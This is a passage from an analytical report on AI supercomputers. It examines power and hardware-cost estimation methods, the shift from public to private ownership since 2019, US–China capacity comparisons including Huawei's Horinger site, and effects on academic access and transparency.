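The full TDP would overestimate the power demand of an ordinary data centre. According to Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, planners usually assume that equipment will draw 25–50% less than its rated power, because different programs peak at different times and few push the hardware close to its limit. AI training can produce much more extreme peaks, since thousands of chips do the same kind of work at once. The full rating is therefore a reasonable guide to the power a training system must be able to draw, but an electricity bill calculated from it would be too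 high.

### One overhead factor for every machine

Pilz and colleagues apply the factor of 2.03 to every system, regardless of chip type, but acknowledge that separate factors for each type would be better. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for the dataset, gives the same formula and cites the same NVIDIA server, but now uses a factor of 1.82.

To estimate the power needed by all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI multiplies their TDP by a single factor of 2.5, which covers both the other computing equipment and the cooling. That factor comes from a data centre that uses a more recent NVIDIA server, the GB200 NVL72. Applied to Colossus, the three sets of numbers give:

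| Factor for other computing equipment | PUE | Combined factor | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 1.10 | 2.23 | 313 MW |
| 1.82 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 280 MW |
| – | – | 2.50 | 350 MW |

If a machine has a known number of well-documented chips, the choice of method changes the estimate by little more than 10% in either direction.

The error can be much larger for older machines. Summit's V100 chips have a TDP of 300 watts, so the 2025 formula gives 27,648 × 300 W × 2.03 × 1.22 ≈ 20.5 MW, but the catalogue lists Summit at 13 MW. Part of the difference may come from what Oak Ridge includes in its figure, but a factor taken from a 2022 server may also be wrong for a machine designed several years earlier.

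This matters for the growth rate because many other machines from Summit's time have only estimated power figures. If the formula overstated power by 50% at the start of 2019, and the error shrank steadily to zero by March 2025, power would have grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year, rather than the published 1.95.

### What the 0.97 correlation means

To check the formula, Pilz and colleagues compared estimated and reported power for the systems that had both. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line. This is good evidence that the formula ranks machines correctly by power, but weak evidence that the estimates themselves are accurate.

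A correlation does not change when every estimate is too high or too low by the same factor. If the formula gave exactly twice the true power for every system, the correlation would be 1. Similarly, revising the overhead factor from 2.03 to 1.82 lowers every estimate by 10% and leaves the correlation at 0.97.

The wide range of sizes also makes a high correlation easy to achieve. The systems in the catalogue run from a fraction of a megawatt to 300 MW, so an error of 50% is small compared with differences of a hundredfold or more. If the systems' power typically differs from the middle value by a factor of five, a correlation of 0.97 on a logarithmic scale would still be consistent with estimates that are typically off by a factor of about 1.5. A few very large machines could produce most of the correlation on an ordinary scale.

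The comparison has two further problems. The systems with reported power include many scientific machines from the Top500 list, while the formula matters most for company clusters. For the Top500 machines, the team also multiplied both the reported and the estimated figures by the same PUE, so the comparison would not reveal an error in the PUE. The median ratio of estimated to reported power would test directly for bias, but the study does not give it.

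A constant percentage error in the power estimates would change their level but not their growth rate. If every estimate were a fifth too high, Colossus would need about 250 MW, but the power demand of leading systems would still have doubled roughly every year.

### The cost formula

Where no price was available, Pilz and colleagues estimated hardware cost with a method adapted from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*:

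Hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first two factors add the cost of the rest of the server and the network between servers, and the last applies a 15% discount for buying in bulk. Their product is 1.71, so each dollar of chips at the listed price corresponds to $1.71 of hardware.

The study's estimate for Colossus is $7 billion, or $35,000 per installed chip. Working backwards gives the chip price:

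$7 billion ÷ (200,000 × 1.71) ≈ $20,400

That is on the low side. The same study assumes an average price of $25,000 per chip for the versions NVIDIA sold to China in 2023. At that price, Colossus's hardware would cost about $8.6 billion.

The factor of 1.64 comes from three comparisons. Cottier and colleagues divided the price of an eight-chip NVIDIA server by eight times the price of a single chip, which gave 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. They used the average for all other chips. The comparisons did not include the H100, although H100s and H200s supply 77% of the performance in the 2025 catalogue.

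The factor of 1.23 comes from an estimate that networking makes up 19% of the price of a large H100 cluster, since 100 ÷ 81 ≈ 1.23. Another expert estimated 10–20% for A100 clusters, which would put the factor between 1.11 and 1.25.

### Discounts, TPUs and threefold errors

The 15% discount is the most doubtful number in the formula. Pilz and colleagues chose it partly because it brought their estimates closest to the reported costs. They also cite analysts at Citi, whose figures imply that Microsoft paid a third less than other buyers. If Microsoft and the others bought equal numbers of chips, the average discount would be about 16%.

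Colossus would cost $8.2 billion at full price and $5.5 billion with Microsoft's discount. National laboratories may get even larger discounts, since companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip. The reported costs come mainly from public projects, so they are a poor guide to what companies pay.

Some reported costs are the planned value of a contract rather than the final bill, and some include several years of operation. The chip prices often come from retailers. The team used the latest price from before each system opened, which may be quite different from the price the owner paid.

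Google's TPUs have no market price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost in two ways. For the TPU v4, they got $2,203 per chip by scaling from the manufacturing cost of an H100, and $12,119 by scaling from the selling price of a comparable GPU. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, which is more than twice the lower estimate and less than half the higher one. The 2025 catalogue's TPU prices are also based on comparisons with NVIDIA chips.

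Given these uncertainties, Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost of a system to be within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that range is roughly $2 billion to $22 billion. If the errors are independent, the trend is much more certain than any single cost, because errors of this size across 57 systems would normally change the yearly growth factor by less than a tenth. Errors that many systems share, such as a wrong discount applied to every company, would not cancel out.

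### Growth from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to the same top-ten systems they used for performance. The table gives yearly growth factors with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Yearly growth factor | 16-bit performance | Fastest available format |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.95 (1.77–2.15) | 1.78 (1.60–1.99) |
| Hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 1.76 (1.58–1.97) |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) | 1.51 (1.39–1.63) |
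| Performance per dollar | 1.36 (1.29–1.42) | 1.51 (1.43–1.60) |

Power and cost both doubled in just under 13 months. The study's chart caption gives a slightly different interval for power, 1.6 to 2.2. Neither interval accounts for errors in the formulas applied to all systems.

Power grew more slowly in the right-hand column only because a different number format changes which machines rank in the top ten. Each machine needs the same amount of electricity however analysts count its operations. The change in ranking lowers the growth factor from 1.95 to 1.78, a difference about as large as the whole statistical uncertainty.

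Efficiency looks less favourable among the record-holders. The last three columns are calculated from the study's figures for performance, power and cost. Sunway OceanLight is missing because the study has no power or cost figures for it.

| System | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | Billion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | Billion 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | Hardware cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
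| Summit | 13 MW | $200 million | 270 | 17 | $15 million |
| Frontier | 40 MW | $600 million | 360 | 24 | $15 million |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | 40 MW | $900 million | 610 | 27 | $23 million |
| Colossus | 300 MW | $7 billion | 660 | 28 | $23 million |

From Summit to Colossus, power rose 23-fold (a factor of about 1.7 a year) and cost rose 35-fold (about 1.8 a year). Performance per watt rose only 2.5-fold (1.16 a year) and performance per dollar only 1.6-fold (1.08 a year). The fitted trends imply that both would improve more than sixfold over the same period.

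This gap exists partly because Summit was unusually good for its time, while the fit also includes weaker early systems. Mixing reported and estimated figures probably widens it. If Summit's power were the formula's 20.5 MW instead of the reported 13 MW, performance per watt would have risen nearly fourfold.

The last column suggests a similar problem with cost. The two government machines cost about $15 million per megawatt and the two company machines about $23 million. Government discounts are a more likely reason for the difference than chip prices in general, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time. If the largest companies also negotiated deep discounts, the formula overstates what they paid. Removing a 1.5-fold difference between the start and end of the period would lower the growth in hardware cost from 1.92 to about 1.8 times a year.

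### Why power grows more slowly than performance

The power needs of leading machines grew by a factor of 1.95 a year, and their performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34. Performance equals power multiplied by performance per watt, so it should have grown by a factor of about 2.6 a year (1.95 × 1.34). This is close to the fitted 2.54, and missing data for some systems could account for the difference.

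Most of that improvement came from the chips, whose speed has risen faster than their power draw. The H100's TDP is 2.3 times the V100's, but its 16-bit speed is 7.9 times as high, so it does 3.4 times as many operations per watt. Across the leading systems, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and total power by a factor of 1.95, so power per chip rose by about 22% a year.

Better cooling could contribute very little to efficiency gains because specialised AI facilities already lost little power to cooling. The study assumes that PUE fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which raised facility efficiency by 11% over six years, or less than 2% a year, while total efficiency rose 34% a year. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 9% of facility power.

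Pilz and colleagues did not measure these PUE values at individual sites, so the small role of cooling is partly an assumption of their model. But the conclusion would hold even if the values were quite far off. If PUE had fallen from 1.43, the average for ordinary data centres, efficiency would have risen by only 30% in six years, while the fitted trend implies nearly sixfold growth.

The model also assumes that chips always draw the same share of the power used by a system's computing equipment, so it cannot detect savings in processors, storage or switches. However, the overall rate agrees well with other evidence. Pilz and colleagues calculate from the Top500 study by Benhari and colleagues that the efficiency of the most efficient traditional supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.31 a year between 2013 and 2023.

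Power has continued to grow more slowly than performance since the catalogue's last entries. Epoch AI, which infers many sites' power from their cooling equipment, finds that since 2024 the highest IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the highest computing capacity every seven months.

### Hardware cost and training cost

Training costs appear to have grown faster than the cost of supercomputers. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0–2.9), using models published up to the end of 2023.

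That figure is an amortised cost, which includes only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the training run. They estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run accounted for only $40 million in lost value and electricity.

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why their growth rate of 1.9 is lower than the 2.4 for training costs. The first is that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so each run uses up more of the hardware's value. This is a good explanation, since 1.9 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7, which is within the interval for training costs. The second is that spending on research staff has increased. This cannot explain the difference, because the 2.4 figure excludes staff costs, which Cottier and colleagues estimated separately for just four models.

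The cost of buying the hardware for those training runs is a closer comparison. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.0, which barely overlaps the catalogue's 1.76 to 2.11. The longer training runs cannot explain this gap, because a machine's purchase price does not depend on how long anyone uses it.

However, one sample consists of machines that developers used for the largest training runs from 2016 to 2023, while the other consists of the fastest machines from 2019 to 2025, including government systems built for science. The guesses about TPU prices also affect the results, since excluding models trained on TPUs raises the growth in amortised training cost from 2.4 to about 3 times a year.

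### The cost of a whole site

The hardware figures exclude land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Analysts usually estimate the cost of a complete site per gigawatt of power, and recent estimates range from $30 billion to $60 billion.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported an estimate of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein, well below NVIDIA's figure of $50–60 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimated $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) describes the Bloomberg scenario with the lowest total, for a site near Abilene, Texas.

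| Estimate | Date | Cost per gigawatt | Of which computing equipment | Gigawatt of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2025 | $44 billion | $30 billion | server power |
| Bernstein | November 2025 | $35 billion | about $20 billion | data centre capacity |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | $50–60 billion | – | data centre capacity |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | September 2026 | $41 billion | about two-thirds | campus capacity |
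| Bloomberg | October 2026 | $30 billion | $17.1 billion | data centre capacity |
| Epoch AI | December 2026 | $38 billion | $26 billion | IT power |

Epoch AI's cost estimate went from $44 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt in a year, almost entirely because the unit changed. The older figure is per gigawatt of power for the AI servers alone. The newer one is per gigawatt for all the computing equipment, which Epoch AI assumes uses 1.14 times as much power as the servers. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion. Per gigawatt of facility power, both estimates come to about $30 billion.

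Similar differences in the unit may explain part of the spread between the other estimates. But Bernstein thinks NVIDIA's figure is high because the company is looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) also gives a high range for the biggest cloud companies, $45–55 billion.

Estimates for the building alone vary just as much. Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* reports that the consultancy Turner & Townsend puts the American average at $12.08 million per megawatt, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. This figure excludes land and utility works and is for a 60 MW air-cooled design, which is smaller and simpler than the leading AI sites. Epoch AI also allows $12 billion per gigawatt for construction and land, but its cost model uses Turner & Townsend's index, so the two estimates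 are not independent.

Cushman & Wakefield, a property consultancy, gives a much higher average of $17.6 million per megawatt, excluding chips, according to Exame. The consultancy reports that construction costs have risen 21% since its late-2024 edition. Pilz and colleagues cited $11.7 million from its 2025 guide, but a 21% rise from that figure would give only $14.2 million, so the two averages probably cover different kinds of project or different costs.

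These site estimates can be used to check the $7 billion figure for Colossus. That figure works out to about $25 billion per gigawatt for 284 MW of computing equipment, close to the $26 billion that Epoch AI now assumes. Adding construction at $12 billion per gigawatt brings the cost of the whole site to about $10.4 billion.

Loynds reports that Epoch AI currently puts the site at about 340 MW and $12.9 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that cost matches 340 MW of IT power, so the figure is comparable to the 284 MW of IT power, not the 313 MW for the whole facility. Chips added since March 2025 could account for some of the increase.

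Equipment still accounts for most of a site's costs once it is running. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site with 1 GW of IT power costs a big American cloud company $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the purchase price. At the model's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, with the equipment drawing 71% of its capacity on average and a PUE of 1.14, power costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. The lifespan of the chips affects the total far more than power does. The total rises to about $13 billion a year if the owner has to replace the computing equipment after three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

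## Who owns AI supercomputers: from public institutions to companies

In 2019, national laboratories still owned the largest AI supercomputers, but no government has spent nearly as much on a single machine as today's leading systems cost. Pilz and colleagues name Frontier and El Capitan as the most expensive government projects, at about $600 million each, less than a tenth of their $7 billion estimate for Colossus.

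To measure how far ownership has moved since then, the team assigned each system in the catalogue to a sector:

- Private, if the owner is a company.
- Public, if the owner is a government body or a university.
- Mixed, if the owners come from both sectors, or if a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project.

The total includes the 16-bit performance of all 470 systems, not just the top ten, but excludes each machine once an upgraded version replaces it.

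| Share of catalogued performance | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private | under 40% | about 80% |
| Public | about 60% | about 15% |
| Mixed | very little | about 5% |

When performance is measured in the fastest number format each chip offers, the private share in 2025 is about 85%. The study does not explain how it classifies state-owned companies such as China Telecom. If it counts them as private, the private share includes some machines that a government ultimately controls.

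Companies gained share because they built larger systems and many more of them. A government usually builds a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve millions of users. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle that began in the early 2020s, when products such as GitHub's Copilot showed that large models could earn money. Investors paid for bigger machines, which companies used to produce better models, and those models attracted more users and investment.

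### The public sector grew while its share fell

Pilz and colleagues estimated growth rates by fitting separate trends to the leading private and leading public systems, excluding those with mixed ownership. Epoch AI calculated how fast each sector's combined capacity grew.

| Yearly growth factor | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems (90% interval) | 2.7 (2.5–2.9) | 1.9 (1.6–2.2) |
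| All systems combined | 2.7 | 1.8 |

For the leading systems, the difference in growth rates between the sectors has a p-value of 0.022. If both sectors had grown at the same rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 1 time in 45.

The public sector's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, or nearly fortyfold between January 2019 and March 2025. Its share of the total fell only because private capacity grew several hundredfold.

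El Capitan, the largest public system in March 2025, had 22% of Colossus's performance and was about 12.6 times as fast as Summit, the largest public system in January 2019. The performance of the largest public system therefore grew about 1.5 times a year, slower than the fitted rate of 1.9 because Summit is such a high starting point.

El Capitan's relative position has since fallen much further. Its 22% of Colossus is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, up from its earlier figure of 1.11 million, and at 1,246 MW, which makes it the largest known site by power as well. El Capitan has about 3% of that performance. (This assumes that its chips compare with the H100 at 8 bits as they do at 16.)

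### How reliable is the 2019 figure?

Pilz and colleagues suggest that their data may understate the shift to private ownership, because companies publish less about their machines than governments do. This argument holds for the private share in 2025 but is weaker for the change since 2019, because companies were also secretive then. If the team missed many private systems in 2019, the public sector's starting share was lower than the reported 60%.

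The table shows what the true private share would be if the catalogue had found a smaller fraction of private capacity than of public capacity in both years. This simple calculation leaves out mixed systems.

| Coverage of private systems compared with public ones | True private share, 2019 | True private share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40% | 84% |
| Half as complete | 57% | 91% |
| One-fifth as complete | 77% | 96% |

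The private share rises by 44 percentage points in the top row but by only about 20 in the bottom row, so if secrecy stayed constant, the catalogue would overstate the shift in percentage points. It would understate the shift only if companies became harder to track, relative to governments, during those six years. It is at least as likely that they became easier to track, because journalists paid much more attention to AI hardware after 2022.

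A modest gap in coverage would be enough to erase the public majority in 2019. If the catalogue included 1.5 times as large a share of public systems as of private ones, the two sectors were level. A gap that size is easy to believe, since public laboratories submit their machines to the Top500 list and the catalogue has under 4% of Google's TPUs.

The ratio of private to public capacity rose about eightfold, from 0.67 to 5.3. For changes in coverage alone to explain this rise, the team's coverage of private systems would have had to improve eightfold relative to its coverage of public ones. In China, the one country where the team could track coverage over time, coverage varied by a factor of two. Companies' share of capacity therefore almost certainly grew a great deal, but it is uncertain whether public institutions ever owned most of the world's AI computing capacity in the period studied.

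Evidence about AI models also suggests that companies were ahead early. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computation for their time, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers have dominated this group since 2017, two years before the catalogue's study period begins. Both findings can be true, because laboratories used machines like Summit mainly for physics, chemistry and other sciences. But they are also consistent with companies having had large clusters in 2019 that nobody reported.

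Chip sales offer a way to check recent ownership estimates without relying on announcements. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese buyers held just over 5%. That leaves less than a quarter for everyone else, including xAI, CoreWeave, other companies, and all governments and universities outside China. These figures allow for a public share of 15%, but the true share is probably lower.

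The catalogue's size threshold slightly lowers the public share, because it excludes most university clusters. A hundred missing clusters of 500 H100-equivalents each would add 50,000, or about 5% of the catalogue's total. Including them would noticeably raise the public share within the catalogue but hardly change it worldwide.

### Owner, operator and user

An AI supercomputer's owner is often not the organisation that uses it. One company may own the land and building, another the chips, and a third may rent the whole machine to train its models. Some sites also have an operator that runs the equipment for the others.

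The table shows the five largest sites in late November 2026, in order of computing capacity, and their users, as listed by Epoch AI. The last row adds Colossus 1, called Colossus elsewhere.

| Site | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
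| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |

Prometheus is the only one of the five largest sites whose owner is also its sole user. Anthropic or OpenAI uses each of the other four, but neither company owns any of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that both developers rent nearly all their computing capacity, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

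Both the owner and the user of Colossus 1 have changed. xAI built the machine and trained its Grok-3 model there. At that time, xAI was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. SpaceX later bought xAI, and the machine's only listed user is now Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. Ownership records alone would not show this change in user.

Abilene has had a longer chain of contracts. According to the catalogue's 2025 notes on its planned later phases, Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The data centre developer Crusoe was also involved. Epoch AI's 2026 record lists only Oracle and OpenAI.

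The meaning of "owner" also varies across these datasets. For a planned site at Ellendale, North Dakota, Epoch AI lists the building's developer, Applied Digital, as the owner, although CoreWeave was going to rent it. *AI Chip Owners* instead informally assigns capacity to the company that controls the chips. Outside investors may own part of a site through a joint venture, as at some of xAI's data centres, and a company may pledge its chips as security for a loan.

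These complications barely affect the split between public and private, because every organisation in the chains above is a company. They matter much more for rankings of companies. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Anthropic and OpenAI own almost none. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than the estimated cost of all the hardware in Colossus in 2025.

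Government agencies and universities can rent private supercomputers through cloud services, and companies sometimes train models on public ones. Pilz and colleagues think the French developer Mistral probably trained its Mistral Large model on Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy.

### Public programmes since 2025

Governments are still building AI supercomputers, though mostly on a smaller scale than companies. Lux, which the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory added in 2026, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s in 8-bit performance. That is about 0.7% of Colossus 2's performance, below the catalogue's 1% threshold for an AI supercomputer.

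The European Union has the most ambitious plan. It already supports "AI factories", which give researchers, start-ups and small firms access to computing. According to the think tank interface, it plans to add five AI gigafactories for training and running the most advanced models. Each would be about four times as large as an AI factory and more than twice the size of El Capitan, with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. But 100,000 H100-equivalents is half of what Colossus had in March 2025 and about 7% of what Colossus 2 has now.

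A €20 billion fund is supposed to cover about a third of the capital cost of each gigafactory. That implies total spending of about €60 billion, or €12 billion per site if the fund is divided evenly. A site with the minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost a little over $3 billion, assuming Epoch AI's current estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt and as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. The budget could therefore pay for sites several times larger than the minimum, if companies supply the other two-thirds.

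With a third of the money coming from public funds, the gigafactories would count as mixed. The same is true of many large projects that governments present as national infrastructure. The catalogue's planned systems include several:

- A campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building, with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of its Stargate UAE site and, in mid-2026, projected 250,000 H100-equivalents there by December.
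- Data centres in Saudi Arabia for the company Humain, beginning with 18,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips and growing to as much as 500 MW.
- A 1 GW campus in France with French and Emirati investment, planned for 2028 with close to 500,000 chips.

If the largest of these projects open on schedule, the mixed category could grow quickly from its 5% share. The contracts would determine whether that growth returns influence to the public sector. In Abu Dhabi, for example, a state-backed campus will supply an American company.

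Japan and Britain, both leading countries in traditional supercomputing, have played only a small part in the growth of AI systems. Japan's Fugaku illustrates why. On Linpack it runs at 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the 5.6 × 10¹⁷ of Microsoft's Eagle. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and Pilz and colleagues put it at 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁹ for Eagle. Fugaku's 8-bit performance is equivalent to that of only about 2,200 H100s.

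Unlike the gigafactories, Britain's AI Research Resource and the similar National AI Research Resource in the United States are mainly meant to give academic researchers computing time. Comparing them with the largest company machines is therefore not a fair measure of their success.

### Where the systems are

The move to private ownership also changed which countries lead. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the world cloud computing market in 2019. As companies replaced governments as the main buyers of AI supercomputers, most of the growth took place in the United States, and countries that had been strong in public machines fell behind.

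In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the catalogue's total performance and China about 15%. These shares are uncertain because the catalogue's coverage is low, especially of the chips NVIDIA designed for China, and because Pilz and colleagues anonymise the Chinese entries they publish. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The size of the American lead also depends on the unit:

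| Catalogue total, March 2025 | H100-equivalents | 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 9.1 × 10²⁰ |
| China | 110,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| European Union | 50,000 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| US total divided by China's | 7.7 | 4.8 |

Pilz and colleagues write that the American total is almost nine times China's, a ratio that matches neither column. The columns differ because chips without 8-bit circuits count for less in H100-equivalents, and these chips seem to be more common in the Chinese systems.

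Later estimates based on trade and sales data also put the United States far ahead, but some measure where computing capacity was delivered and others measure who owns it. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of capacity at the end of 2025.

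China's 5% share excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, that total is about 20 million, and adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%. Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips rented abroad.

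Estimates of China's total capacity vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent calculations, one from the supply of chips and one from the needs of Chinese AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but that figure could be off by as much as a factor of ten. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a higher estimate of 4.6 million from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. This includes about 1 million that Chinese users reach through foreign cloud services, and those chips can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used from China.

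### Huawei's Horinger site

Comparing individual sites avoids some of these problems. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and put its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

Huawei has not published the site's computing capacity, so the researchers estimated its electrical power from satellite images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they counted and measured the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and based the power estimate on that. They then used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. As a check, they compared the 286 MW of cooling capacity at four buildings, three of them already operating, with the site's 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. The three figures are close enough to support the power estimate, but they do not show how many chips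 Huawei has installed.

The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly 76% of the H100's speed, so the 910Cs alone equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the current total as 81,000, with 170 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

The 7% figure uses the earlier estimate of 1.11 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. With the newer figure of 1.475 million, Horinger has about 5.5% as much computing performance as Colossus 2. It uses about 14% as much power, a higher proportion because its chips are less efficient. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets about 1,180, or 2.5 times as many. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

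Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger. It had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, or 9% of Colossus 2's current capacity. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is also wider than the gap between their total capacities, since Chinese companies may spread their chips over more sites. Horinger is good evidence that Huawei cannot yet match the largest American sites, but China's total capacity can't be reliably estimated from it.

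### Effects on academic research

Researchers' two main concerns about private ownership are that academics will lose access to the most powerful machines and that governments and the public will know less about how companies develop AI.

Besiroglu and colleagues provide much of the evidence on academic research. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry members reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. In 2022, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Companies alone produced 16 of these, and universities alone produced one.

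The divide also exists among universities. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that large technology firms and the 50 highest-ranked universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning took off, while the presence of less prestigious universities had declined. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities to access to computing power.

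Access to machines is unlikely to be the only cause. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities also lack the engineers needed to run large clusters, and that academics choose a wider range of topics, many of which need little computation. One of their examples suggests that public ownership would not be enough. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) by an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of proteins. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, which then had the world's largest known AI supercomputer. Even so, its training took less than 1% of the computation used for the largest industry model known when Besiroglu and colleagues wrote.

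Many academics have responded by studying models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers on Google's BERT, an openly available language model, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Studying released models lets researchers do useful work without a supercomputer, but companies decide which models researchers can examine in detail.

### Less public information

The same study tested whether company researchers share less of their work. Of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 69 came with published code. All-academic teams published their code 81% of the time, and the fitted model predicts about 49% for all-industry teams. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms, though the study describes it as 32% less likely.

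The sample is small, and the published standard error implies that having only industry authors reduces the odds of releasing code by anywhere from about 10% to 95%. The study classified papers by where their authors worked, not by who owned the computers, so it cannot separate the effect of private hardware from that of a company's wish to protect its products.

Companies have incentives to test their own models, and they can observe how a model behaves with millions of users, which academics cannot. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt these incentives are strong enough, because customers find it hard to judge the risks of AI and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a competitor.

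Governments also know less about supercomputers owned by companies than about those in their own laboratories, and they may have no reliable record of what companies have built in their territory. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report their total capacity and the performance of their largest systems. The uncertainty over China's capacity and the catalogue's 10–20% coverage both support their point that public information is poor. Site-level estimates from satellite images have since made the largest machines much harder to hide, but they reveal little about what users do with them.

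### Can researchers rent what they need?

Pilz and colleagues agree in principle with the usual reply to concerns about academic access, which is that researchers can rent a supercomputer from a cloud company instead of owning one. But they say that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academics can afford.

If a whole site with 1 GW of IT power costs a cloud company $8.5 billion a year and supplies about 1.18 million H100-equivalents, as at Colossus 2, each H100-equivalent costs the company roughly 80 cents an hour. Renting 5,000 of them for a month would then cost about $3 million, before the cloud company adds any profit. Training GPT-3 again, which would take just under 400,000 chip-hours, would cost around $300,000.

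A well-funded university group could therefore afford to repeat the largest training run of 2020, but could not come near the scale of a developer that spends almost $10 billion a quarter. The argument that academics can rent computing power is strongest for research on small and medium-sized models, which includes much work on how models function and fail.

Renting chips also doesn't give researchers access to a company's unpublished models. To address this, Besiroglu and colleagues recommend independent audits and structured access, in which a developer lets approved researchers study a model under controlled conditions without handing it over. They would also direct public computing programmes towards work that companies have less reason to fund, such as research on safety and on how large models work internally.

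## Satellite images and permits: the largest sites since 2024

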